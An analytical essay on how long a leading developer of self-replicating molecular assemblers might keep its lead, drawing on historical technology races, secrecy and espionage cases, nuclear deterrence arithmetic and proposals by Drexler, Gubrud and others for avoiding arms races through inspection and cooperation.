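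Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case among the military technologies. The first ones were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. Over roughly a thousand years, earlier explosives had improved only from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, which also mattered to military planners in 1945, though it considered the evidence weak.

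Some jumps happened because a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Early aircraft became faster every year but could not cross the Atlantic. When one had the range in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace points out that somebody tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted a similar jump in missile speed before 1957. A sudden change in one measure can therefore follow years of visible progress in another, as it might with an assembler nearing full closure.

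### Which leads get into the record

Bostrom's sample of famous races is biased because he chose technologies that both superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons and had the scientists and money to pursue. Leads over other countries lasted far longer. He dates the first French atomic bomb to 1960 and the first Chinese one to 1964. China first launched a person into space in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin, and in his table no other country had followed. A leader with no serious rival might therefore have decades, but a group in a famous race probably has a capable opponent, so lags of a few months to five years are a better guide in that case.

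Most important technologies were never races of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but his success gave the United States no special advantage over other countries, and every developed country now has electricity. Lists of strategic races leave out electricity and cars, so they exaggerate how often a technical lead gives a state an important advantage. An assembler could be like electricity if many countries could buy one soon after the first appeared.

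The record is incomplete in the other direction too. Historians know of the British lead in cryptography only because the government eventually disclosed it, and other secret leads may have ended without anyone learning of them. Leads that have not yet ended are also easy to leave out, though they may prove to be the longest.

None of the six lags in Bostrom's table involved the leader attacking the follower's laboratories or factories. The figures show how long capable rivals took to catch up when the leader mostly let them work. Bostrom suggests that a leader far enough ahead might stop leaks from its own programme or sabotage its competitors' programmes. Either would make the lead last longer than the historical lags imply.

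## How an assembler might be copied or kept secret

The replication that is supposed to give the leading force its power also makes its lead easier to lose. If a general-purpose assembler can copy itself from common chemicals, anyone who has a working device and its instructions can make more. A spy who stole an atomic bomb in 1945 would have had only one bomb, and his government would still have needed a reactor or a separation plant to make a second.

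A rival might develop its own assembler, steal a device or the design files, take captured products apart, buy an assembler, or receive one as a gift.

### Rivals who develop their own

The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, imagines a race in which Japan comes first. A Japanese government laboratory builds a molecular manipulator and announces its results but keeps its methods secret. The secrecy "scarcely delays" anyone else. Once the demonstration shows that such a device is possible, even cautious agencies pay for similar projects. A French laboratory that had already begun work soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles, and the United States follows a year later.

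The story is invented, so its dates are not evidence, but its reasoning is sound. A public success removes the doubt that kept other governments from funding the work, as Hiroshima did for Stalin, and a rival does not have to find the same solution as the leader. The chapter also points out that nuclear weapons spread even though they need exotic materials, which assemblers would not, and that the world has many thousands of chemists. It mentions a scanning tunnelling microscope built for a school science fair in the 1980s, though that was far less capable than the instruments that now transfer carbon atoms at 4 kelvin.

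A rival only a stage or two behind might need just months to catch up. One that started from nothing after the announcement would probably need years. A rough guess is four, the time between the first American and Soviet atomic bomb tests.

### Stealing a device

A milligram of Freitas and Merkle's proposed assemblers would contain about 250 million of them, and a laboratory that had tonnes would not notice the loss. If the leading force had one tonne and a thief took one milligram, the thief would be 30 doublings behind, which is a month at one doubling a day. The thief's government would also need tanks, pure feedstock and control equipment, but it could prepare these beforehand. A reasonable estimate for the whole operation is a few weeks to a few months. If the assemblers still depended on a part supplied from outside, the thief would need a supply of that part as well.

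Drexler's 1986 replicator carried its own plans, so a stolen one would have come with instructions for making more. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a later design by Freitas and Merkle in which the molecular constructors store no plans. Instead, one large computer sends instructions to all of them at once. Freitas and Merkle call this the broadcast architecture. Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. He and Freitas chose this design because it makes the constructors smaller and easier to redirect to a new product, and because a constructor that escapes can do nothing on its own.

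The broadcast architecture also makes a constructor nearly useless to a thief who does not have the program. But the program might not be hard to steal. If each of the 20 million atoms in Drexler's minimal assembler needed 100 bits of instruction, the program would take up 250 megabytes and fit easily on a memory card. A spy might not even need access to the computer. If the instructions travel as pressure pulses through a liquid, a sensor in the tank could record them for someone else to play back. Encryption would prevent this, but every constructor would then need decoding machinery, the kind of machinery the broadcast architecture is meant to eliminate.

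### Stolen files and captured products

Copying a file takes minutes and leaves the original in place, so the leading force might never learn that a rival had copied it. How useful the file is depends on what the rival already has. For a rival without an assembler, the most useful files would describe how the leader made its first one. They would save time, as espionage did for the Soviet Union, but they would leave out some of the laboratory's tacit knowledge, so the rival might still need a year or more.

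Once an assembler worked, the files would be much more complete. The program has to specify every motion the machine makes to build a copy, so no step depends on a worker's skill. A rival with the same type of assembler could start building from stolen files the same day. If its assembler used different reactions, its engineers would have to adapt the designs and retest them, which might take weeks or months.

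A rival would learn less from a captured product than from a captured assembler. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed intact in the Soviet Far East, and in 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy. The copy first flew in May 1947. Soviet engineers had the whole aircraft but still had to work out how to make its parts, beginning with the metal sheet, because Soviet mills rolled sheet to metric thicknesses. A captured panel of diamond would be harder to copy, because its structure would not show which tools and reactions produced it. A rival without assemblers would learn mainly that such panels were possible.

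A rival that already had assemblers could learn far more from a captured product. *Engines of Creation* describes disassemblers, machines that would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record where everything was. At a million atoms a second, one disassembler could take apart the 18 billion structural atoms of a respirocyte, Freitas's artificial red blood cell, in five hours. A captured product would therefore hardly help a rival get its first assembler, but could help it catch up very quickly afterwards.

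### Sale or gift

Buying an assembler would be the fastest way to get one, since the buyer would wait only for delivery and some training. A company might sell assemblers for profit. A government might share them with allies who had helped pay for the work, or offer them to a rival in the hope of ending a race.

A government that had delivered one general-purpose assembler could not take back its help a month later, because the recipient would already have made more. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was able to stop helping China build an atomic bomb. It promised China a sample bomb in 1957, but in 1959 it withdrew the offer and then its advisers. China had to finish the work alone and tested its first bomb in 1964.

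### Drexler's tactics for the leading force

Drexler saw this problem in 1986 and suggested several ways for the leading force to share the benefits of assemblers without giving away the assemblers. One was the limited assembler, which makes only a fixed range of products and cannot make another assembler. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a later chapter on the same idea, divides molecular machines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device passed inspection, special-purpose systems could make it cheaply for everyone, and people could have what they wanted without breaking the safety rules.

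Someone who stole a limited assembler would get a supply of its products but not a production base. This protection would be weak if only software imposed the limit, and much stronger if the machine were physically unable to make other motions. Even then, a rival could study its tools. The leading force would also need general-purpose assemblers to build the limited ones, and the general-purpose assemblers would still be worth stealing.

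Drexler's sealed assembler laboratory was meant for people who wanted to experiment. It would be about the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors would surround that space, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge that destroyed everything inside. Users could direct the assembler arm from a computer and see the results, but could not take anything out.

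The laboratory's seal would prevent theft, but a chemist who spent a year working with the laboratory would still learn which reactions work and how reliably. That is much of what a rival would need to know to build an assembler outside it.

He also suggested dividing the knowledge among the workers, so that nobody would know the whole procedure. Groves tried this on the Manhattan Project by forbidding scientists to discuss their work outside their own section. The physicist Leo Szilard objected so openly that he spent the rest of the war "frustrated and something of a pariah", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history. But the scientists at Los Alamos had to combine their knowledge to design the bomb, so they talked to one another fairly freely. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed what he learned to the Soviet Union.

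The last tactic was to destroy the records of how the first assembler was made. Britain did something similar with Colossus, an electronic computer that helped to break German codes. It had ten at the end of the war, dismantled most of them, and ordered their designer, Tommy Flowers, to burn his drawings. The public learned nothing about Colossus until the 1970s, but this secrecy did not give Britain a monopoly on electronic computers. An American team developed ENIAC without the drawings, and it was public knowledge by February 1946. Burning the drawings also did not erase what people remembered. Max Newman, whose section had used Colossus, went to Manchester and helped to start the computer project there.

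Drexler admitted that measures like these would only delay others. They would make theft harder, but they would not slow a laboratory that was close to building an assembler on its own. Delay could still be enough if, for example, the leading force needed six months to exploit its assembler and its secrets did not leak until the third year.

### Who else has designs

Any rival that expects assemblers can prepare its own stock of designs in advance, using whatever others have published. Phoenix's nanofactory design is an 84-page paper in an open journal. When Treder announced it in 2003, he quoted Phoenix's view that such factories might be quicker and easier to develop than many people assumed, and therefore a better investment. In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, an American non-profit, published a detailed experimental route to a first nanofactory, which is also publicly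 available.

In 2008, Yudkowsky considered a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating machines, with one of them a week ahead. Even with machines that multiply so fast, a week would be nowhere near enough to take over the world unless others had already published fully debugged weapon designs that the winner could build at once. The winner would also need weapons or some means of governing, which take a great deal of engineering.

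If the world had published them, the group that came second would have them too. Suppose that the leader needs a time E₁ to exploit its assembler and the rival, starting L later, needs E₂. The leader then has usable power before the rival for a time

L + E₂ − E₁.

If a leader and its rival work from the same published designs and each need three weeks, a leader who starts one week ahead stays one week ahead. If the leader has a private stock of designs and the rival needs a year to produce its own, the lead grows to 50 weeks. A leader with a short lead therefore needs a stock that is both ready and private to make a sudden jump in power. A leader several years ahead could make the jump with published designs, but its rivals would know what to defend against.

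The 50-week lead is also less secure than it looks, because the rival would have assemblers for nearly all of that time and a theft of the leader's files could erase the lead in an afternoon.

### What secrecy costs

A stock of designs is harder to prepare in secret, because outside engineers cannot find mistakes in drawings they haven't seen. *Policy and Prospects* supposes that researchers in classified programmes would fall behind their open colleagues, who exchange news informally long before it appears in journals. The historian William McNeill blamed secrecy for the Royal Navy's choice of an inferior system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913, and thought this choice badly hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland. Other historians dispute that the rejected system was better.

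Secrecy might only slightly delay the correction of ordinary design faults. If each round of testing removes half of the remaining faults, a secret programme that starts with twice as many as an open one needs only one extra round. With an assembler, that round might take three days, or about two weeks if the faults were hard to trace. The more serious danger is that a closed group chooses the wrong kind of machine and no outsider points out the mistake. Secrecy would also slow the research that leads to the first assembler, so a secret programme might lose the race to build it.

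A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the American defence department, looked at this trade-off in 1970. It concluded that classification is most worthwhile close to design and production, where it covers detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and least worthwhile for research. It thought the government could cut the amount of scientific and technical information it classified by as much as 90 per cent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, the members thought that the United States might gain more than it lost from complete openness, though they did not consider this practical at the time.

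A leading force that followed this advice would do its chemistry in the open and hide only its production designs. It would benefit from outside criticism, but so would its rivals, who would probably be closer behind when the first assembler worked.

Ord (2022) describes cases in which secrecy about the atomic bomb worked and others in which it failed or backfired. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, got a discouraging result and, partly for that reason, relied on scarce heavy water instead. They never had a working reactor. But Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans had a bomb project when the names of well-known scientists vanished from the journals. If the few laboratories that now work on mechanosynthesis suddenly stopped publishing,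 it would be just as noticeable.

### Calendar time and technical distance

The United States and the Soviet Union usually followed each other by a few months to five years, but those lags are not a direct guide to assemblers. If better tools made all research ten times faster, the 49 months between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs would bring as much progress as about 40 years at the old rate. A rival four years behind would then be far more outclassed than the Soviet Union was in 1948.

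Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, made an argument of this kind in 2019. He considered a world in which AI causes something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year lead was plausibly enough for a decisive strategic advantage during and after the real Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, an equivalent lead would be about four months to three years. Leads that long are fairly common today, so he concluded that one project might well gain a decisive advantage even if no single breakthrough put it far ahead.

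He later decided that he had made an important mistake by confusing two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that only the leader has and the time that others need to reach the same point. If everyone gains 100 ideas a year, a leader with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead. If progress speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and most of them are public, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead.

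Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that each rely on their own discoveries. If most progress comes from shared discoveries, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

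One commenter asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". He also expected leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, which would help a leader keep its secrets. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in the past.

How long a leading force could stay ahead in assemblers depends largely on whose research it uses. If it used its own molecular machines to develop better ones, and published nothing, it could keep its lead in time while the technical gap widened. If it drew mostly on the world's research, its lead in time would shrink as that research accelerated. A lead of several years, like the American lead over the Soviet Union in building the atomic bomb, would then be hard to keep.

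### Two leads compared

Suppose any group needs six months to exploit an assembler. The table compares a leading force two years ahead of its nearest rival with another that is one month ahead.

| Months after the leader's first assembler | Leader two years ahead | Leader one month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rival has nothing | The rival's first assembler works |
| 6 | The leader has usable power | The leader has usable power |
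| 7 | The rival has nothing | The rival has usable power |
| 24 | The rival's first assembler works | Both have had usable power for over a year |
| 30 | The rival has usable power | Both have had usable power for nearly two years |

With a two-year lead, the leader has 18 months in which it can act against a rival that has no assemblers. If the lead is only one month, the rival has already been multiplying its own machines for five months when the leader gets its first products, and the leader stays ahead in products for about four weeks.

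Theft can turn the first case into something close to the second. If spies take a working device and its program in the third month, the rival will have usable power in the ninth, and the leader's advantage shrinks from two years to three months. If they also take designs the leader has already corrected, the rival can skip some of the testing and finish sooner. The leading force therefore needs its best security during the first six months, when its staff is growing, its machines are multiplying and hundreds of engineers need access to the files.

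The rival may also not need to match everything the leader has. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper about competing AI systems, bases its models on how long it takes to develop an attack, how long it takes to develop a defence, and how far the defender lags behind the attacker. If the leader's first weapons were ready in month six and a defence against them took three months to build, a rival one month behind would have the defence in month four, two months before the weapons, while a rival two years behind would not have it until month 27.

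## Whether a technical lead would become control

A leading force whose rivals have no defence against its products still has to turn those products into power over other people. It might gain a cost advantage, making goods more cheaply than anyone else, or a military advantage, which makes it likely to win battles. It might be able to disarm its rivals by destroying or disabling their weapons before they can use them, at a loss it is willing to accept. Or it might achieve lasting rule, in which people elsewhere obey it for years and no new challenger appears.

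These outcomes have different exploitation times. An assembler's owner might undercut other manufacturers within months and finish testing its first self-steering machines within a year. A system that could disarm a nuclear power would have to be far more refined. Suppose that useful weapons take one year and the ability to disarm a rival takes four. A leader two years ahead would be the only one with such weapons for two years, but its rival would get them a year before the leader could disarm it.

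A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is a superiority that would allow lasting world domination. A country that could sink every foreign fleet but could not survive a nuclear reply would not have one. A government could have such an advantage and never use it, and Bostrom gave several reasons why human leaders might hold back, including dislike of risk and doubt about whether the advantage is real.

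### What Drexler expected the leading force to do

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that the leading force would probably gain an overwhelming military advantage, but only until other groups built assemblers of their own. It would therefore have a strong reason to use its power to stop them from catching up, and Drexler expected it to do so. It would not have to conquer anyone. It might sabotage foreign laboratories, or demand inspections and offer the products of limited assemblers in return. If this worked, a lead of a year or two could become permanent.

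Drexler feared that an oppressive state in that position might get rid of its people. States have always needed people to work and fight for them, which has given even tyrants some reason to keep their subjects alive, but a state with self-copying machines and advanced artificial intelligence would not need them.

He moves quickly from a military advantage to the power to stop other countries' research. A nuclear-armed country ordered to close its laboratories could refuse, as Stalin refused to be intimidated even when he had no bomb. The leading force would then have to back down or attack a country that could still destroy some of its cities.

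### Gubrud's reasons to doubt a large lead

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland thought that a country with a large enough lead could probably disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties. He did not think any country would get such a lead.

Gubrud complained that people who imagine future weapons usually give them to one side only. In their scenarios, the weapons work perfectly, and the enemy neither copies them nor attacks its opponent's weak points. American planners had recently drawn such lessons from the 1991 Gulf War, in which precision weapons and stealth aircraft helped defeat Iraq quickly. But Iraq had no allies and its technology was a generation old, so the war gave little idea of how a war between equals would go.

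He expected early progress to be spread over several countries, because the chemistry, electronics and biotechnology behind an assembler were already being developed worldwide. A real race would probably start only when an assembler seemed about five years' work away. The United States, Japan and Europe would then lead, with Russia, China, India, Israel and others joining in. Recent work on placing atoms fits this picture so far, since it comes from laboratories in several countries, which have published most of it.

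Gubrud also argued that the cost of a head start rises steeply with its length. Suppose that general scientific progress halves the cost of building a first assembler every year, and that it will cost 10 billion dollars in year ten. Finishing three years earlier, in year seven, would cost 80 billion, and finishing six years earlier, in year four, would cost 640 billion. A country with only 5 billion to spend would finish in year eleven.

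This makes a long lead unlikely but does not rule out a useful one. If exploiting the technology took a year, a three-year lead would be ample for a military advantage. A rich government could find 80 billion dollars, but it would have to commit the money before anyone had shown that the machine would work. Gubrud expected scepticism to prevail unless there was a threat as frightening as the one that started the American atomic project. He thought a country that got ahead would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented competitors.

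### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers an attack can still do terrible damage in return. Gubrud expected it to keep working until molecular systems were very refined. An advanced country might eventually weaken deterrence by giving its whole population deep shelters, building enormous numbers of missile interceptors, and secretly disabling its opponent's weapons beforehand.

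All of this would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads, a surprise attack disables 95 per cent of them, and defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. On average, 1.5 warheads get through. If each warhead's fate is independent, the chance that at least one reaches its target is about 78 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the attack and defences together could let through no more than about one warhead in 30,000.

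The attacker could not be sure of this performance in advance. It could test its machines against copies of the other country's weapons, but not against the real ones or precautions it had failed to discover. As with new chips, parts that worked separately might fail together, and the opponent would be trying to make them fail.

A country falling behind could also make the task harder by building more warheads and hiding them better. Gubrud estimated that China or India could have tens of thousands within about ten years using ordinary technology. With 3,000 warheads instead of 300, the attack in the example would let about 15 through. But ten years is much longer than most technical leads, so a country that wanted this protection would have to start well before its rival had an assembler.

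Gubrud doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He thought leaders of a democracy would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war even against a large country without nuclear weapons. American restraint after 1945 is some evidence for this, though the small American stockpile also helps explain it. A dictator might hesitate less, which is why Drexler cared so much about who would have the technical lead.

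### Governing after a victory

A leader that had disarmed everyone would still have to stop them from rearming. As Yudkowsky remarked, self-copying machines do not by themselves give anyone the means to govern. A government needs to know what people are doing, give orders they understand, and deal with those who disobey.

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 reached Baghdad and defeated the Iraqi army in about three weeks. American troops then stayed for more than eight years, at times numbering about 170,000. Despite an overwhelming military advantage throughout, they never fully controlled the country, which had fewer than 35 million people.

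Molecular manufacturing might replace many of those soldiers with machines. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), a later book for general readers, Drexler imagined one-gram devices containing sensors and powerful computers, so cheap that 100 billion dollars would buy about one for every square metre of land on Earth. Together they would weigh about 150 million tonnes. A million tonnes of molecular factories that made their own weight every two days would need about ten months to build them all. Building one device for every hundred square metres would take three days.

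Making the sensors might therefore be fairly quick. The ruler would also need a system that could tell a secret laboratory from a brewery in every country, and officials or machines to act on what it found. The system's designers could test much of this at home before the assembler existed, and an authoritarian state would have more practice than a democracy. But the designers would have little experience of foreign populations trying to deceive them.

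### Why equal powers could still go to war

If several countries acquired assemblers at about the same time, none of them would have a decisive strategic advantage. Gubrud nevertheless expected this to be very dangerous, drawing on two ideas from the study of nuclear strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a lot by getting ahead or lose a lot by falling slightly behind. A crisis is unstable if whoever moves first gains an advantage in the fighting that follows.

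His reasoning starts from the gap between the weapons a country has and the weapons it could have. A country with assemblers could multiply its forces many times over at little cost, so keeping them small would take deliberate restraint. A few cautious increases would lead other countries to respond, and each response would seem to justify the next increase.

If factories could copy themselves, even a short delay would leave a rival far behind. In the late 1940s, a rival whose atomic stockpile grew as fast as the American one but started two weeks late would have been about 5 per cent behind. With factories that double every two days, the same delay would leave the leader with 128 times as many factories as the rival. A government that suspected a secret build-up would therefore want to begin its own without waiting for proof.

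Countries would also know they were not exactly equal. One with slower factories or fewer resources might start early and in secret to compensate, then feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. A stronger country that saw a competitor growing quickly might attack while it was still ahead.

As the build-up went on, opposing forces would come into close contact at sea, in space and along borders. More machines would mean less distance between them and less time to react. An attacker could order all its machines to strike at the same moment, while the victim's machines could respond only after an alarm reached them, and many might be destroyed by then. Submarines had made the Cold War safer because they could survive a first attack by hiding, but vast numbers of small sensors could detect them anywhere.

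Gubrud imagined that a build-up might take a day or even a few hours. Limits on power and cooling would probably stretch this to weeks or months, which would give diplomats more time. But a country that started late would be outnumbered until it caught up, and its opponent would know that the opportunity would not last.

He found a partial precedent in the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1950s the United States planned to strike first if a major war seemed unavoidable, and long-range missiles then cut the warning time to minutes. Both sides generally accepted only later that neither could win. The example suggests that rivals can learn to live with a terrible weapon, but that the most dangerous period may come while they are learning. With assemblers, weapons might keep changing too fast for rivals to adapt.

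### Acting before the jump

Rivals who expect a sudden jump have a reason to act while the leading force's assembler is still unfinished, because they can no longer stop that force once it can disarm them. They might spy, sabotage the laboratory, threaten war or build more nuclear weapons.

Suppose a government believes that there is a probability p that its rival will soon be able to disarm it. It would suffer a loss V if that happened. Acting now costs C and has a probability q of preventing the loss. The government has a reason to act if

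qpV > C.

If V is 100, C is 10 and the action has an even chance of working, the government should act whenever it puts p above 20 per cent. This calculation uses the government's estimate, not the true probability of a jump, so a government could start a war over an assembler that would never have worked, or that would have taken ten years to become dangerous.

The rival can make the same calculation. If it expects an attack on its laboratory, it may hurry, hide its work or attack first. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call this a "Hobbesian Trap" in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Neither side wants a war, but each may strike because it fears that the other will. Gubrud thought a large one-sided lead implausible, but he considered rivals' fear of one the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

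Governments have already reacted to technology that did not exist. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, partly based in space. At a meeting in Reykjavik in 1986, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. They failed to agree, mainly because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the defence to laboratories and Reagan refused. The United States never built the system Reagan described.

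Acting early can also make the threat worse. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started operating, because the Israeli government feared that Iraq would use it to make a bomb. Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret programme. An assembler project would be easier to hide than a reactor, so a government that lost a laboratory to an attack might respond by building several more in secret.

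The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes how a race could take this form without anyone planning it. Trade disputes lead governments to keep their research secret. Military planners, unsure what their rivals intend, then prepare for what those rivals could do. Advanced molecular machines first appear as weapons in a race among several countries, each quietly preparing to strike first.

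### Drexler's later case for cooperation

Drexler still worried about military imbalance in *Radical Abundance*. In a passage quoted in Hanson's 2013 Overcoming Bias post, Drexler observed that competitors usually reach a technical threshold years apart, and argued that fast development and production could make the resulting differences much larger. Hanson objected that Drexler gave no good reason to expect the technology itself to arrive suddenly. He pointed out that a jet's ability to circle the world quickly does not mean that the first country to industrialise could have conquered the world.

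The book also argued, more optimistically, that countries would have less cause to fight over resources and export markets if they could make what they needed from common materials. Hanson replied that people who become richer still want more, and that countries with less energy or poorer designs would still feel poor. Drexler answered that he had meant the interests that states go to war over, not the desires of individuals. That is a fair distinction, but states also fight over things that factories can't make plentiful, such as territory, religion and prestige.

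Abundance might even remove a reason for peace. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the technology think tank IEET, argues that countries which no longer need to trade will have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud feared the same thing, and expected new quarrels over the oceans and space once assemblers made it possible to exploit them. The effect would be weaker if Hanson is right that most countries will go on trading because they gain from specialising.

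Drexler has since written mostly about artificial intelligence, but his argument about abundance applies to any technology that greatly expands production. In his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he argues that much larger resources can reduce the incentive for conflict, even though a larger share for one side still means a smaller share for the other. Suppose two equal states could multiply their combined resources a thousandfold. If they share equally, each doubles its resources about ten times. If one takes everything, it doubles them about eleven times. A state that valued each doubling equally would prefer to fight only if its chance of winning were better than 90 per cent, even if losing would leave it with everything it has today.

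Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) puts this into a table of outcomes. If two powers both cooperate, each gets 95 points. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try, each might get either result. On these figures, if resistance is certain, a power should try to dominate only if it has at least a 97.5 per cent chance of winning. *Don't Bet the Future*, from the same year, adds that uncertainty about what new systems can do makes such confidence hard to justify.

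These invented numbers also show how cooperation could fail. A power that expects its rival to keep cooperating gets 100 points by cheating and only 95 by keeping its word. Each power must therefore be able to see what the other is building in time to respond. Drexler proposes shifting the competition towards defensive weapons, with inspection methods that protect legitimate secrets. He calls the strategy coercive cooperation because one power may have to pressure another into an arrangement that benefits both.

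Such an arrangement is more likely to last if each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and if defence is easier than attack. Drexler takes both conditions from the political scientist Robert Jervis and believes advanced AI could help meet them. Assemblers make the first condition harder to meet, since a factory that makes interceptors could quickly switch to making missiles. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler said that almost all parties might come to see well-prepared security systems as benign, but he admitted that serious policy discussion did not yet consider the possibility.

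### Sharing the power to enforce

Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann propose that no single country should hold the power to enforce peace. They oppose a takeover even by a well-meaning group, because they think preventing any ruler from doing great harm is safer than searching for the right one. Their model is a constitution under which the branches of government check one another.

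For molecular weapons, Peterson and colleagues build on Drexler's 1986 idea of an active shield, a network of devices to detect and stop attacks. Engineers from many countries would design the network openly, and all the participating countries would switch it on at the same time. Its devices would monitor one another as well as everybody else, and act against any device that malfunctioned. They would reveal information to people only when they detected a warning sign that everyone had agreed on in advance.

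Design-ahead helps here because engineers could work on the shield before anyone had an assembler. Peterson and colleagues concede that it also helps an attacker, and they see "no simple answer" to the risk that one country might be able to build its part of the system before the others and decide to strike instead. The shield would also have an effective monopoly of force, so whoever wrote its rules or found a flaw in its software would have something close to the control that the plan is meant to prevent.

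Gubrud proposed a more modest start, in which countries would agree not to build huge arsenals or the facilities to produce them, and would let others check. A large build-up would be hard to hide, because machinery that grows to a million tonnes by doubling every two days would draw about 290 gigawatts during the last doubling, more than nearly every country generates. But the same machinery would need only about three megawatts, roughly what a large hospital or factory uses, to reach ten tonnes, and it could grow from there to a million tonnes in about five weeks. Inspectors who watched only for heat and power would have less than five weeks to raise the alarm. To get more warning, they would need regular access to the laboratories. Governments would be more likely to grant that access before any of them had a working assembler.
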